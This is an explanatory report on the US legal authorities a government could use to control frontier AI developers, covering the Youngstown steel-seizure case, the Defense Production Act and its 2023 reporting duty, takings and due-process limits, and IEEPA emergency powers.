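# Legal powers and early steps toward United States government control of frontier AI

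## What state control would mean, and the constitutional limits on it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They are private-sector companies whose managers decide what to build and whom to sell it to. The federal government's power over those decisions rests mostly on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as war production, foreign trade and military procurement, and on whatever authority the Constitution gives the president directly. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts how that dispute brought into public debate a question that specialists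 had mostly discussed among themselves, namely when a government would decide that an AI lab was too important to leave in private hands.

### What there is to control

A developer's most portable asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. When customers use a model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's servers, as an analysis in Lawfare points out.

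Computing capacity is much harder to move. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at an AI lab, compares the leading labs to heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid capacity, gas turbines and raw computing power. The staff matter as much. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) attributes AI progress more to data curation, large computing budgets, management techniques and technical know-how than to patentable inventions. Much of that know-how is held by employees, who can resign. If a government copied today's weights but lost the staff, newer models would soon overtake the one it had.

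Another decision is when to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. A government might care only about release decisions.

### Degrees of control

The mildest form of control is buying. The government decides what it will pay for, and the company decides everything else, including whether to sell. A federal judge who ruled against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic still accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

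The government goes a step further when it attaches conditions on security, access or permitted uses to its purchases. A company can refuse those conditions and lose the contract, but how free that choice is depends on what else officials threaten. Lawyers call it jawboning when officials get their way through informal pressure instead of a binding order. The Cairo Review uses "soft nationalization" for the broader trend in which contracts, security rules and pressure increase government control without changing ownership.

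Restrictions on sale or release let the government decide who may receive a model or when it may be released. The company still chooses what to develop and how to run its business within those limits. Export controls are one such restriction, requiring a license before technology goes abroad or to a foreign national inside the country. They can also affect a company's own staff. Lawfare notes that a control on weights would apply to Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom may be the researchers needed to fix a security problem.

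A restriction can stop a company from acting, but it can't make the company produce anything. With a compulsory order, the government can require the company to hand over information, for example, or to fill a government order ahead of its other customers' orders. Management stays in place and runs the rest of the business.

Part ownership is the hardest form of state control to classify, because its effect depends on the rights that come with the shares. An ordinary minority stake gives the government some votes and a claim on profits. A golden share gives it a veto over named decisions, whatever the size of its stake. In both cases, managers still make the decisions that the government's shares give it no power over.

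Seizure is the most extreme form of state control. The government takes over the owners' power to make decisions, and the owners are left with a claim for compensation. The managers may well keep their jobs, as they did when President Truman seized the steel industry in 1952.

This list ranks the forms of control roughly by how much a company loses in law, from least to most. The ranking doesn't always match how much the government gains. For example, an order delaying a model for a year could matter far more than a passive 10% shareholding.

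Ownership and control are also separated inside the companies themselves. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes, and that a nonprofit holds 26% of OpenAI but appoints its whole board. It also describes the structure that Anthropic set out for its planned stock-market listing, in which a trust holds one special share that lets it appoint a majority of the board, and a company for the founders holds another with 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has a claim on the company's economic value. Porcaro suggests that a government could seize just those two shares and control Anthropic for far less than the price of the whole company. He presents this as a hypothetical, and concedes that a court might be skeptical of such a novel move and that engineers could leave.

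Consolidation, which is distinct from regulation and ownership, means merging several private efforts into one project, or a few, under government direction. The government could impose the same release rules on five competing developers without merging them, or buy one outright and leave the other four competing. It could also, in principle, pool their computers and staff by contract without owning a share in any of them.

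### Presidential power and the steel seizure

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading Supreme Court case on how much of this a president could do without Congress.

In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract. Truman referred the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, whose proposals the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to carry on as operating managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no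 action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30, a district judge ordered the government to stop, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled for the companies by six votes to three, according to Annenberg Classroom.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorized the order. Two laws allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It called the procedure in one of these laws, the Defense Production Act of 1950, too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. When Congress rewrote labor law in 1947, it had voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes.

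Black also found no authority for the seizure in the Constitution. He held that the president's command of the armed forces does not include a power to take private property to keep factories running during a labor dispute. The duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed does not include that power either, because executing laws is different from making them. Congress, he wrote, could have authorized the taking of private property for public use.

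Five other justices in the majority wrote separately, and lawyers now lean most on Justice Robert Jackson. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls his opinion the "gold standard" for analyzing executive power. The center exists to promote his legacy, but few constitutional lawyers would quarrel with the description. Jackson's point was that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and he sorted cases into three groups:

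- **Authorization.** Congress has expressly or implicitly approved the action. The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
- **Silence.** Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to turn on events more than on legal theory.
- **Conflict.** The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

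Jackson classed the steel seizure as a conflict with Congress. The government had conceded that Congress had not authorized it. Congress had not been silent either, because it had already provided three procedures, none of which Truman had used: seizing a plant that failed to fill obligatory government orders, condemning property through the courts, and following the 1947 procedure for labor disputes.

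The justices rejected emergency power less firmly than the vote suggests. Justice Tom Clark joined the result only because Congress had laid down procedures for this kind of crisis. He wrote that without them, the president's power would have depended on the gravity of the situation. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president might do in the face of an imminent invasion or attack. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure, so with Clark, four of the nine justices were prepared to accept some emergency power that no statute had granted.

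Jackson saw little need for such a power. He observed that Congress regularly passes emergency laws that take effect only when a president invokes them, and the Attorney General counted ninety-nine of them in 1939. A president who wanted to control an AI developer would look first to these laws.

### Payment, speech and fair procedure

A president acting under a statute still faces constitutional limits. The first is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Justice William Douglas, concurring in *Youngstown*, thought this requirement was enough to decide the case. He reasoned that even a temporary seizure requires payment and only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can authorize a seizure or make one lawful afterwards.

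An AI developer's valuable property is mostly information. Musser explains that model weights probably can't be copyrighted, since they come from a mathematical training process and have no human author, and that patents suit few advances in AI. That often leaves trade secrecy as the only legal protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had submitted confidential data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides, and the agency could then use the data when it considered competitors' applications. The Court found that this could be a taking where the law had promised secrecy when the company submitted the data. It did not strike down the program, but left Monsanto to seek compensation.

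So the takings rule mainly requires the government to pay for what it does, and the amount it would owe for weights would be hard to predict. Under the main tests Musser describes, a regulation that wipes out all economically beneficial use of property is automatically a taking. Otherwise, courts look at how much value the owner lost, whether the government upset reasonable investment expectations, and how closely the action resembles a classic seizure of property. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, but if an agency copied a model's weights and kept them confidential, the developer would still have a working product and a valid trade secret. It would have a claim, but its loss might look smaller than the model's value. Musser also notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying.

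*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give some protection to algorithms or outputs, but that this does not rule out regulation. The First Amendment also bars officials from using powers they otherwise have to punish a company for criticizing them. This was one of the grounds on which Anthropic won in August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*.

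Due process requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest, unless there is real urgency. That interest can be intangible, and in Anthropic's case it included the company's reputation and its right to compete for federal contracts.

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, provides a more routine check. Courts can set aside an agency's action if it is arbitrary, exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency or skips a required step, so officials need a reason that fits the evidence and the law they are using. The Act does not cover the president personally, so companies usually sue the department that carries out a presidential order, as the steel companies did when they sued Sawyer.

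### An order to hand over model weights

Suppose a president fears an imminent foreign cyberattack and orders the Secretary of Commerce to collect a copy of one developer's weights. The order cites the Constitution and the emergency, but no statute.

The president claims no authorization from Congress. The government would argue that Congress has been silent on whether a president may demand model weights, so the courts should look at the danger. The developer would argue that the demand conflicts with the will of Congress, which has passed detailed laws on what the government may demand from industry and has let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse. By 2024, only the Act's titles on priority orders, production funding and general provisions such as information-gathering remained, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock,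 Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024).

The developer has the better argument, though it is weaker than the steel companies' argument was. The steel companies could point to a vote in which Congress had refused the power Truman used, whereas letting a law expire is more ambiguous. If a court interpreted the expiry as congressional silence, the strength of the evidence for an attack would probably decide the case, and Clark's and Burton's opinions would help the government.

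The developer would also prefer an injunction to compensation. In *Youngstown*, the government argued that the companies could claim compensation later if the seizure was illegal. The Court replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for property officials had taken unlawfully, and that the damage to an operating business would be hard to measure.

A slow court decision would matter more for an AI model than it did for the steel mills. Nearly eight weeks passed between Truman's order and the Supreme Court's decision, and the mills could then go back to their owners. Officials with a copy of a model's weights could run, test and study the model for all of that time. A judge could order them to delete the files, but they would still know what they had learned. If the developer complied without suing, the legal question might never reach a judge.

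## The Defense Production Act, and its first use on AI developers (1950 to January 2025)

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the law a president would most likely cite in an order to an AI developer. Congress passed it in September 1950 to meet the demands of the Korean War, and later presidents have used it for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

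Most powers in the act depend on a judgment about "national defense", a term Congress has widened over the years. It now covers energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space as well as military programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress added civil emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties now use the act to intervene in the economy generally. He objects mainly to subsidies, but the broad definition would also help a president who wanted to give orders to an AI developer. For example, a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software plausibly bears on critical infrastructure.

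### What Congress let lapse in 1953

Congress let four of the act's original seven titles lapse in 1953. Those four covered the requisition of property, price and wage controls, labor disputes, and consumer and real-estate credit.

The requisition power in Title II matters most for a takeover. It let the president take equipment, materials and the facilities needed to make them. He first had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that the government had tried every other way of getting the property on fair terms. The owner was entitled to just compensation. Truman bypassed this power when he seized the steel mills.

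If Title II were still in force, a president could argue that a data center was needed to make defense equipment and, with Congress's permission, take possession of it. The surviving titles don't allow that, so a president who wanted to take over a developer outright would need another existing law or a new one.

### Title I: priority orders and allocations

Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, and to perform it ahead of its other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding who gets how much of them and for what use. The power over contracts excludes employment contracts, so the government could order a developer to supply a model but couldn't order a researcher to stay and work on it.

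To issue a priority order, the president only has to judge that the contract serves national defense and find that the company can perform it. The order does not require a shortage or a declared emergency.

A stricter test applies when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Advanced chips could pass this test during a shortage. It would be harder to justify controlling which civilians can use a trained model, because copying the model costs almost nothing and only the computers that run it are in short supply.

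The Commerce Department runs the main system for issuing priority orders, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Under the system's regulation, a rated order must have a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the order is for national defense and binding on the supplier. The most urgent programs carry a "DX" rating and the rest a "DO" rating. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over ordinary commercial orders.

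The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, and 10 for a DX order. After accepting, it must reschedule other work if that is the only way to deliver on time. It must also put the rating on the orders it places with its own suppliers, so the priority passes down the supply chain. It may not charge the government more than it charges other buyers for a comparable order. Most rated orders are routine, and the Defense Department places roughly 300,000 of them a year.

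A supplier must reject an order that it can't fill by the delivery date, though it has to offer the earliest date it can manage. It must also reject one that would delay an equal or higher-ranked order it has already accepted. The regulation then lets it refuse, if it chooses, in several other cases. Three of them matter for AI:

- The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
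- The supplier doesn't sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

These optional grounds come from the regulation, not the act, and apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so officials can withdraw them for a particular order.

Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Executives would worry more about being prosecuted, and about the government asking a federal court for an injunction, because anyone who defies one risks being held in contempt.

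### Ordering computing time, and ordering a model

Suppose the Defense Department wants to use 10,000 AI chips for 60 days and sends a DO-rated order to a company that rents out computing capacity. The act clearly covers this, because the company already sells the service and the department would pay the usual price. If the data center is full, the company must postpone work for customers without rated orders.

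A developer that uses its chips to train its own models can refuse an ordinary rated order if it has not rented any chips to outsiders in the past two years. If it has rented some out, the regulation requires it to accept rated orders up to the amount, or the share of its capacity, that it sold in that period. A developer that had rented out a tenth of a cluster could therefore refuse an ordinary rated order for the other nine-tenths.

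Officials could respond by overriding the exception or by using the allocation power, which lets Commerce require a company to reserve capacity for rated orders. The regulation allows allocation only when priority orders can't meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. Allocation has been rare since the Cold War, although the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) allocated scarce medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the government reserved most of a developer's computers for a year, the developer could also claim compensation for a temporary taking.

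If the department ordered access to a model that the developer already sells to businesses, lawyers could argue about whether that is a "material" or a service. The act defines materials to include products, components and technical information ancillary to their use, and services to include work needed for defense programs. Access over the internet looks like a service, while a copy of the weights looks more like a product.

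Whether model access is called a "material" or a "service" makes little difference to a simple priority order, because section 101 covers contracts for both. It would matter if the government tried to control who else could use the model, because the scarcity test applies only to a "material". A government lawyer would therefore have reason to call model access a service.

The contract terms are a more difficult question, because developers sell access under usage policies that forbid certain uses. If the department demanded the model without those restrictions, the developer could argue that the department was refusing the regular terms of sale. The department could reply that the exception covers commercial terms such as price and credit, and that otherwise a supplier could escape the act altogether by writing restrictions into its standard contract. Both arguments are reasonable, and little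 case law supports either.

The government's position is weaker still if it asks for a version of the model that doesn't exist, such as one retrained for a military task or stripped of its safeguards. The developer would argue that it doesn't sell that product. The government would point to the act, which lets the president require performance from anyone he finds capable of it, whether or not the company already sells the product. In March 2020, President Trump told his health secretary to use the act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which GM had never sold. That precedent is of limited help to the government because GM was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist manufacturer and did not fight the order in court. If a developer refused to do new engineering, judges would have to decide whether the act can compel it. The Pentagon threatened in 2026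 to use the act on Anthropic in a dispute of this kind.

The same exception would apply to an order for the weights themselves if the developer has never sold or licensed them. A company that licenses its weights to other businesses would have more difficulty defending its decision to refuse such an order. If the government overrode the exception, it would come close to requisitioning the weights, and a court could interpret Title I narrowly because Title II has lapsed.

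### Title III: loans, purchases and subsidies

Title III lets the government support businesses by agreement, through loan guarantees (section 301), direct loans (section 302), and purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies (section 303). The money may go only to "domestic sources", which generally means businesses in the United States or Canada and, in certain circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. The loan section mentions providers of critical infrastructure and the development of technological processes, so an AI data center could probably qualify if officials decided that national defense depended on it.

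The president can easily avoid the spending limits. He must notify Congress before making loans or guarantees totaling more than $50 million, and under section 303, spending more than that to fix a given industrial shortfall requires an act of Congress. But he can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or if he determines that he must act to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. The Congressional Research Service found that presidents use the waiver fairly regularly. Biden invoked it in February 2023, and Trump did so in a series of energy decisions in April 2026.

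Appropriations are a firmer limit, since the president can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. Any unspent, uncommitted balance above $750 million in the act's main fund returns to the Treasury at the end of the year. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027 alone. The largest items the Congressional Research Service lists in that request are chemicals, strategic materials and munitions, not AI.

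Title III can also lead to the government owning part of a company. In July 2025, the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which put the department in line to become its largest shareholder. The company cited section 303 as the legal basis in its filings, although that section doesn't explicitly allow the government to buy shares. An AI developer could decline such an offer, but one that needed money for chips or power might accept. The terms could then give the government a say in decisions that Title I doesn't cover.

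### Title VII: information, liability and cooperation between competitors

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president use regulations or subpoenas to obtain information from "any person" as needed to administer or enforce the act. Officials can also take sworn testimony and inspect records, premises and property. The section expressly allows the president to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. A company that willfully refuses to comply faces the same maximum penalty as under Title I. Officials must generally keep what they collect confidential, though the president can release it if he finds that secrecy would harm national defense.

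Officials could use this power to ask a developer how it protects its weights, how many chips it has and what its next model is likely to do. They might also demand to examine a model on the company's premises, under the power to inspect property. Their authority to take a copy away is more doubtful, because a right to inspect property does not obviously include a right to keep it.

Under Section 707, if a rated order makes a supplier late on another contract, the customer can't recover damages for the delay. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this protection to an aircraft maker that had delivered late because of military demand during the Vietnam War, even though officials had often relied on informal pressure instead of formal orders. This makes it easier for a developer to give in to informal pressure, since it might have a defense against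 its other customers if it put a government request ahead of theirs.

The protection covers claims against the company but doesn't require the government to reimburse the company's losses. Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA orders settled lawsuits by veterans and then asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to require it. A developer that altered a model on the government's instructions could also be left without reimbursement if the model then caused harm and the injured people overcame the developer's legal defense.

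Section 708 is the part of the act most relevant to consolidation. It allows "voluntary agreements", in which competing companies cooperate on a defense problem under government supervision and gain a legal defense against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement, or none at all, couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose. During the pandemic, FEMA used such agreements to share information with makers and distributors of medical supplies. In June 2026, Trump invoked the section for munitions makers (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that preparation took nine months, which suggests the process is slow even when the industry and the government both want an agreement.

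An agreement among AI developers could cover sharing test results and information about security threats, or perhaps pooling computing capacity. Antitrust law is one of the main obstacles to such cooperation today. Section 708 could reduce this obstacle without any transfer of ownership, though each company would still have to consent.

### The 2023 reporting duty

The first use of the DPA on AI developers relied on the information power. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety and security. In one section, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the DPA to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which were powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety.

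The companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the runs and the weights against theft and attack. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Until Commerce chose a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running nonstop at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs use well under half of the theoretical maximum, so a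 month would be more realistic.

These figures were meant to cover the next generation of models. Outside estimates are that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A company that planned a training run above the threshold had to report the plan, so the government would learn about the model before it was trained.

The order gave Commerce 90 days. In late January 2024, the White House announced that the department had used the DPA to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would have to notify the bureau if they had done any work above the thresholds or planned to do so within six months, and then answer its detailed questions. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.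 It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

Republican politicians and free-market groups objected that Biden was using a wartime production law to regulate a civilian technology. The legal objection is based on section 705, which lets officials collect the information they need to administer the DPA. Biden's order neither placed priority orders with AI companies nor funded any production by them, so critics could reasonably conclude that its real purpose was safety oversight, which Congress had debated but not enacted. They could also cite the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance.

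Section 705 gave the government a good answer to part of this. It allows studies of industrial capacity, and Commerce has long used it to send mandatory surveys to other industries. The government can't easily judge whether the AI industry can support national defense without knowing which companies have the largest clusters and whether a foreign government could steal their model weights. That argument is weaker for safety-test results, and a permanent quarterly reporting duty goes further than an occasional survey. The questions on computing capacity and security would probably have survived a lawsuit. The demand for test results was more vulnerable, partly because a developer could also have challenged it under the First Amendment as compelled speech.

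Another objection was that the thresholds measured the wrong thing. The number of training operations is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets rougher as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. But companies had to report their plans, so the thresholds had to use something they could know in advance. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists.

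No court ruled on these arguments before Trump revoked the order. A company that filed its reports could still release whatever it liked, so the order involved much less control than some critics implied. The revocation ended the reporting duty but left section 705 unchanged, and a later president could impose a similar duty by executive order.

### Expiry dates and the reform bill

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. The last long reauthorization, part of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2019, ran until September 30, 2025. Congress missed that deadline, and the act lapsed until November 2025, when a new law extended it to January 30, 2026. Congress later extended it again, to September 30, 2026.

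The next extension was even shorter. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a temporary government funding law, moved the Act's expiration from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 on August 8, and the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) reports that Trump signed it on September 2.

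*Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported on December 3 that Congress had not settled what would happen after December 11. Another temporary funding law looked likely. The White House had suggested one lasting until March 31 (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*), and a Republican senator expected one lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A new funding law would renew the DPA only if it included a provision to do so, as H.R. 6500 did in a part separate from the funding. The annual defense policy bill, also unfinished in early December, could include that provision instead.

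A lapse would stop new rated orders under Title I, but four sections of the act never expire. They include the liability protection in section 707 and the voluntary agreements in section 708, so developers could keep cooperating under an existing agreement. The military can also use other laws. When the act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, President George H. W. Bush used some of them to keep priority orders going for the Gulf War.

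H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the act to September 30, 2031, and change several powers that matter for AI. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026, but as of August 13 no senator had introduced a matching bill. Unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

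The Congressional Research Service reads the bill's best-known restriction as allowing the president to use Title I only to address a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the government has declared. The bill's text supports a narrower reading. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the new condition in section 101(b), which contains the scarcity test for controlling civilian distribution. Ordinary rated orders come under section 101(a), where the bill would only delete the words "or appropriate", so that the president would have to consider an order necessary.

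On that reading, the Pentagon could send a developer a rated order without a declared emergency. The emergency requirement would apply if the government tried to control who in the civilian market could get chips or, if a model counts as a material, who could get the model. The bill would also limit such control to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. The emergency requirement might not stop a determined president, since he can declare a national emergency himself.

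The bill would also raise the maximum fine for violating Title I or refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. Officials could waive or revise regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies under Title I. A new subcommittee would study the effects of emerging technologies, including AI, on national defense.

The bill would limit share purchases more clearly. The government could not use section 303 to buy shares if that would bring its total holding to 15% or more of a company's equity. It could invest only after an official had reported to Congress that the company couldn't raise more equity from private investors on commercially reasonable terms. Few of the leading AI developers could meet that condition today, because they have raised enormous sums privately. The government would also have to try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. The limits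 would not apply to shares the government bought under other laws, and a stake below 15% could still carry special voting rights.

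## Emergency economic powers and the power to seize or classify technology (1917 to 2026)

Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse, but a president can still freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest, and can take it in wartime. This power comes from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The leading AI developers are American companies with foreign investors and customers. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. How much of a developer's property these laws cover depends largely on what counts as a foreign interest.

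### From the 1917 act to IEEPA

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act six months after the United States entered the First World War. In 1933 it extended the act's financial controls to any national emergency the president declared. In December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the president broad power to take over and run foreign-owned property.

In 1942 the government used this power on General Aniline & Film, a large Delaware corporation that made dyes and photographic film. Officials believed that the German chemical company IG Farben controlled most of its shares through Switzerland, so the government took those shares and put in new managers. It did not sell its stake until 1965. This is the closest precedent for taking over an AI developer under either law, but it worked because foreigners held most of the stock. If foreigners held 15% of a developer,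 the government would get only that 15%.

During the Cold War, presidents used the Trading with the Enemy Act to freeze foreign assets, restrict exports and impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Congressional committees then discovered that the country had been in a continuous state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress responded by passing the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA in 1977.

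The 1977 reform confined the older act's main powers to wartime. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, still lets the president take title to the property of any foreign national, including citizens of friendly countries, but only "during the time of war". Lawyers usually read that as a declared war, and Congress last declared one in 1942.

### How IEEPA works

To use IEEPA, the president must first declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. He must name the laws he intends to use, and the emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner only by passing a joint resolution, which he can veto, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers. Presidents declared 71 emergencies between 1976 and July 2021, and the Brennan Center (2021) found that 65 of them relied solely or mainly on IEEPA. Dozens are still in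 force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* requires the president to explain to Congress why the threat comes "in whole or substantial part" from abroad. He must report as soon as he uses the powers and at least every six months afterwards.

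The main power covers property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The foreign party does not have to be an enemy, and an American can hold the property. The president may investigate, regulate, block or prohibit almost any dealing in such property, including its use or transfer. He may also "direct and compel" such dealings and demand records from anyone involved.

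The penalties are much heavier than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A developer that took an unlawful $5 billion investment could therefore owe $10 billion. Willful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years.

When the Treasury blocks property, the owner keeps title but can't sell or use the property without a license. The president can take title only under a narrower power that Congress added in 2001. That power applies when the United States is in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack, and it covers only the property of a foreign person, organization or country that the president determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. On March 20, 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, President George W.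 Bush used this power to take Iraqi state funds in American accounts.

The president also can't use IEEPA to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "information or informational materials". Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988 and extended it to every format and means of transmission in 1994. In 2020, federal judges relied on these exemptions to block the Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

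It isn't clear whether an AI model qualifies. The Treasury limits the exemption to material that already exists at the time of the transaction, so text that a model generates on demand for a user abroad may not qualify, even though it looks like information. The model's weights do exist beforehand, but a court might see them as a working product rather than a publication. The exemption also excludes exports controlled under certain provisions that Congress repealed in 2018.

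This question came up in June 2026, when the Commerce Department relied on export-control law to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls IEEPA an "even shakier" alternative basis for the order, partly because of the exemption. A company that sued over the order has argued that the order restricts informational materials.

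In AI, presidents have mostly used IEEPA to address the industry's foreign connections. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule under the act that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models capable of aiding cyberattacks. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese AI developers, including those that train models using more than 10^25 operations.

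In August 2026, Trump declared an IEEPA emergency over foreign equipment in the electric grid, and his order cited the growing demand for power from data centers and AI. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026), the Energy Department can now prohibit or unwind purchases of equipment connected to certain foreign entities, and can make owners isolate or remove equipment already installed. These powers could delay a developer's new data center, but they give officials no authority over what the developer trains there.

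### The tariff ruling

In February 2025, Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act does not authorize tariffs.

The government relied on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a tariff is a tax, and that when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it does so expressly and with limits. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also applies the word "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

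Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. Only two justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Elena Kagan and two others agreed with the result but thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough. A developer challenging an IEEPA order could therefore hope that six justices would read the act closely, but it couldn't count on a majority to apply the doctrine.

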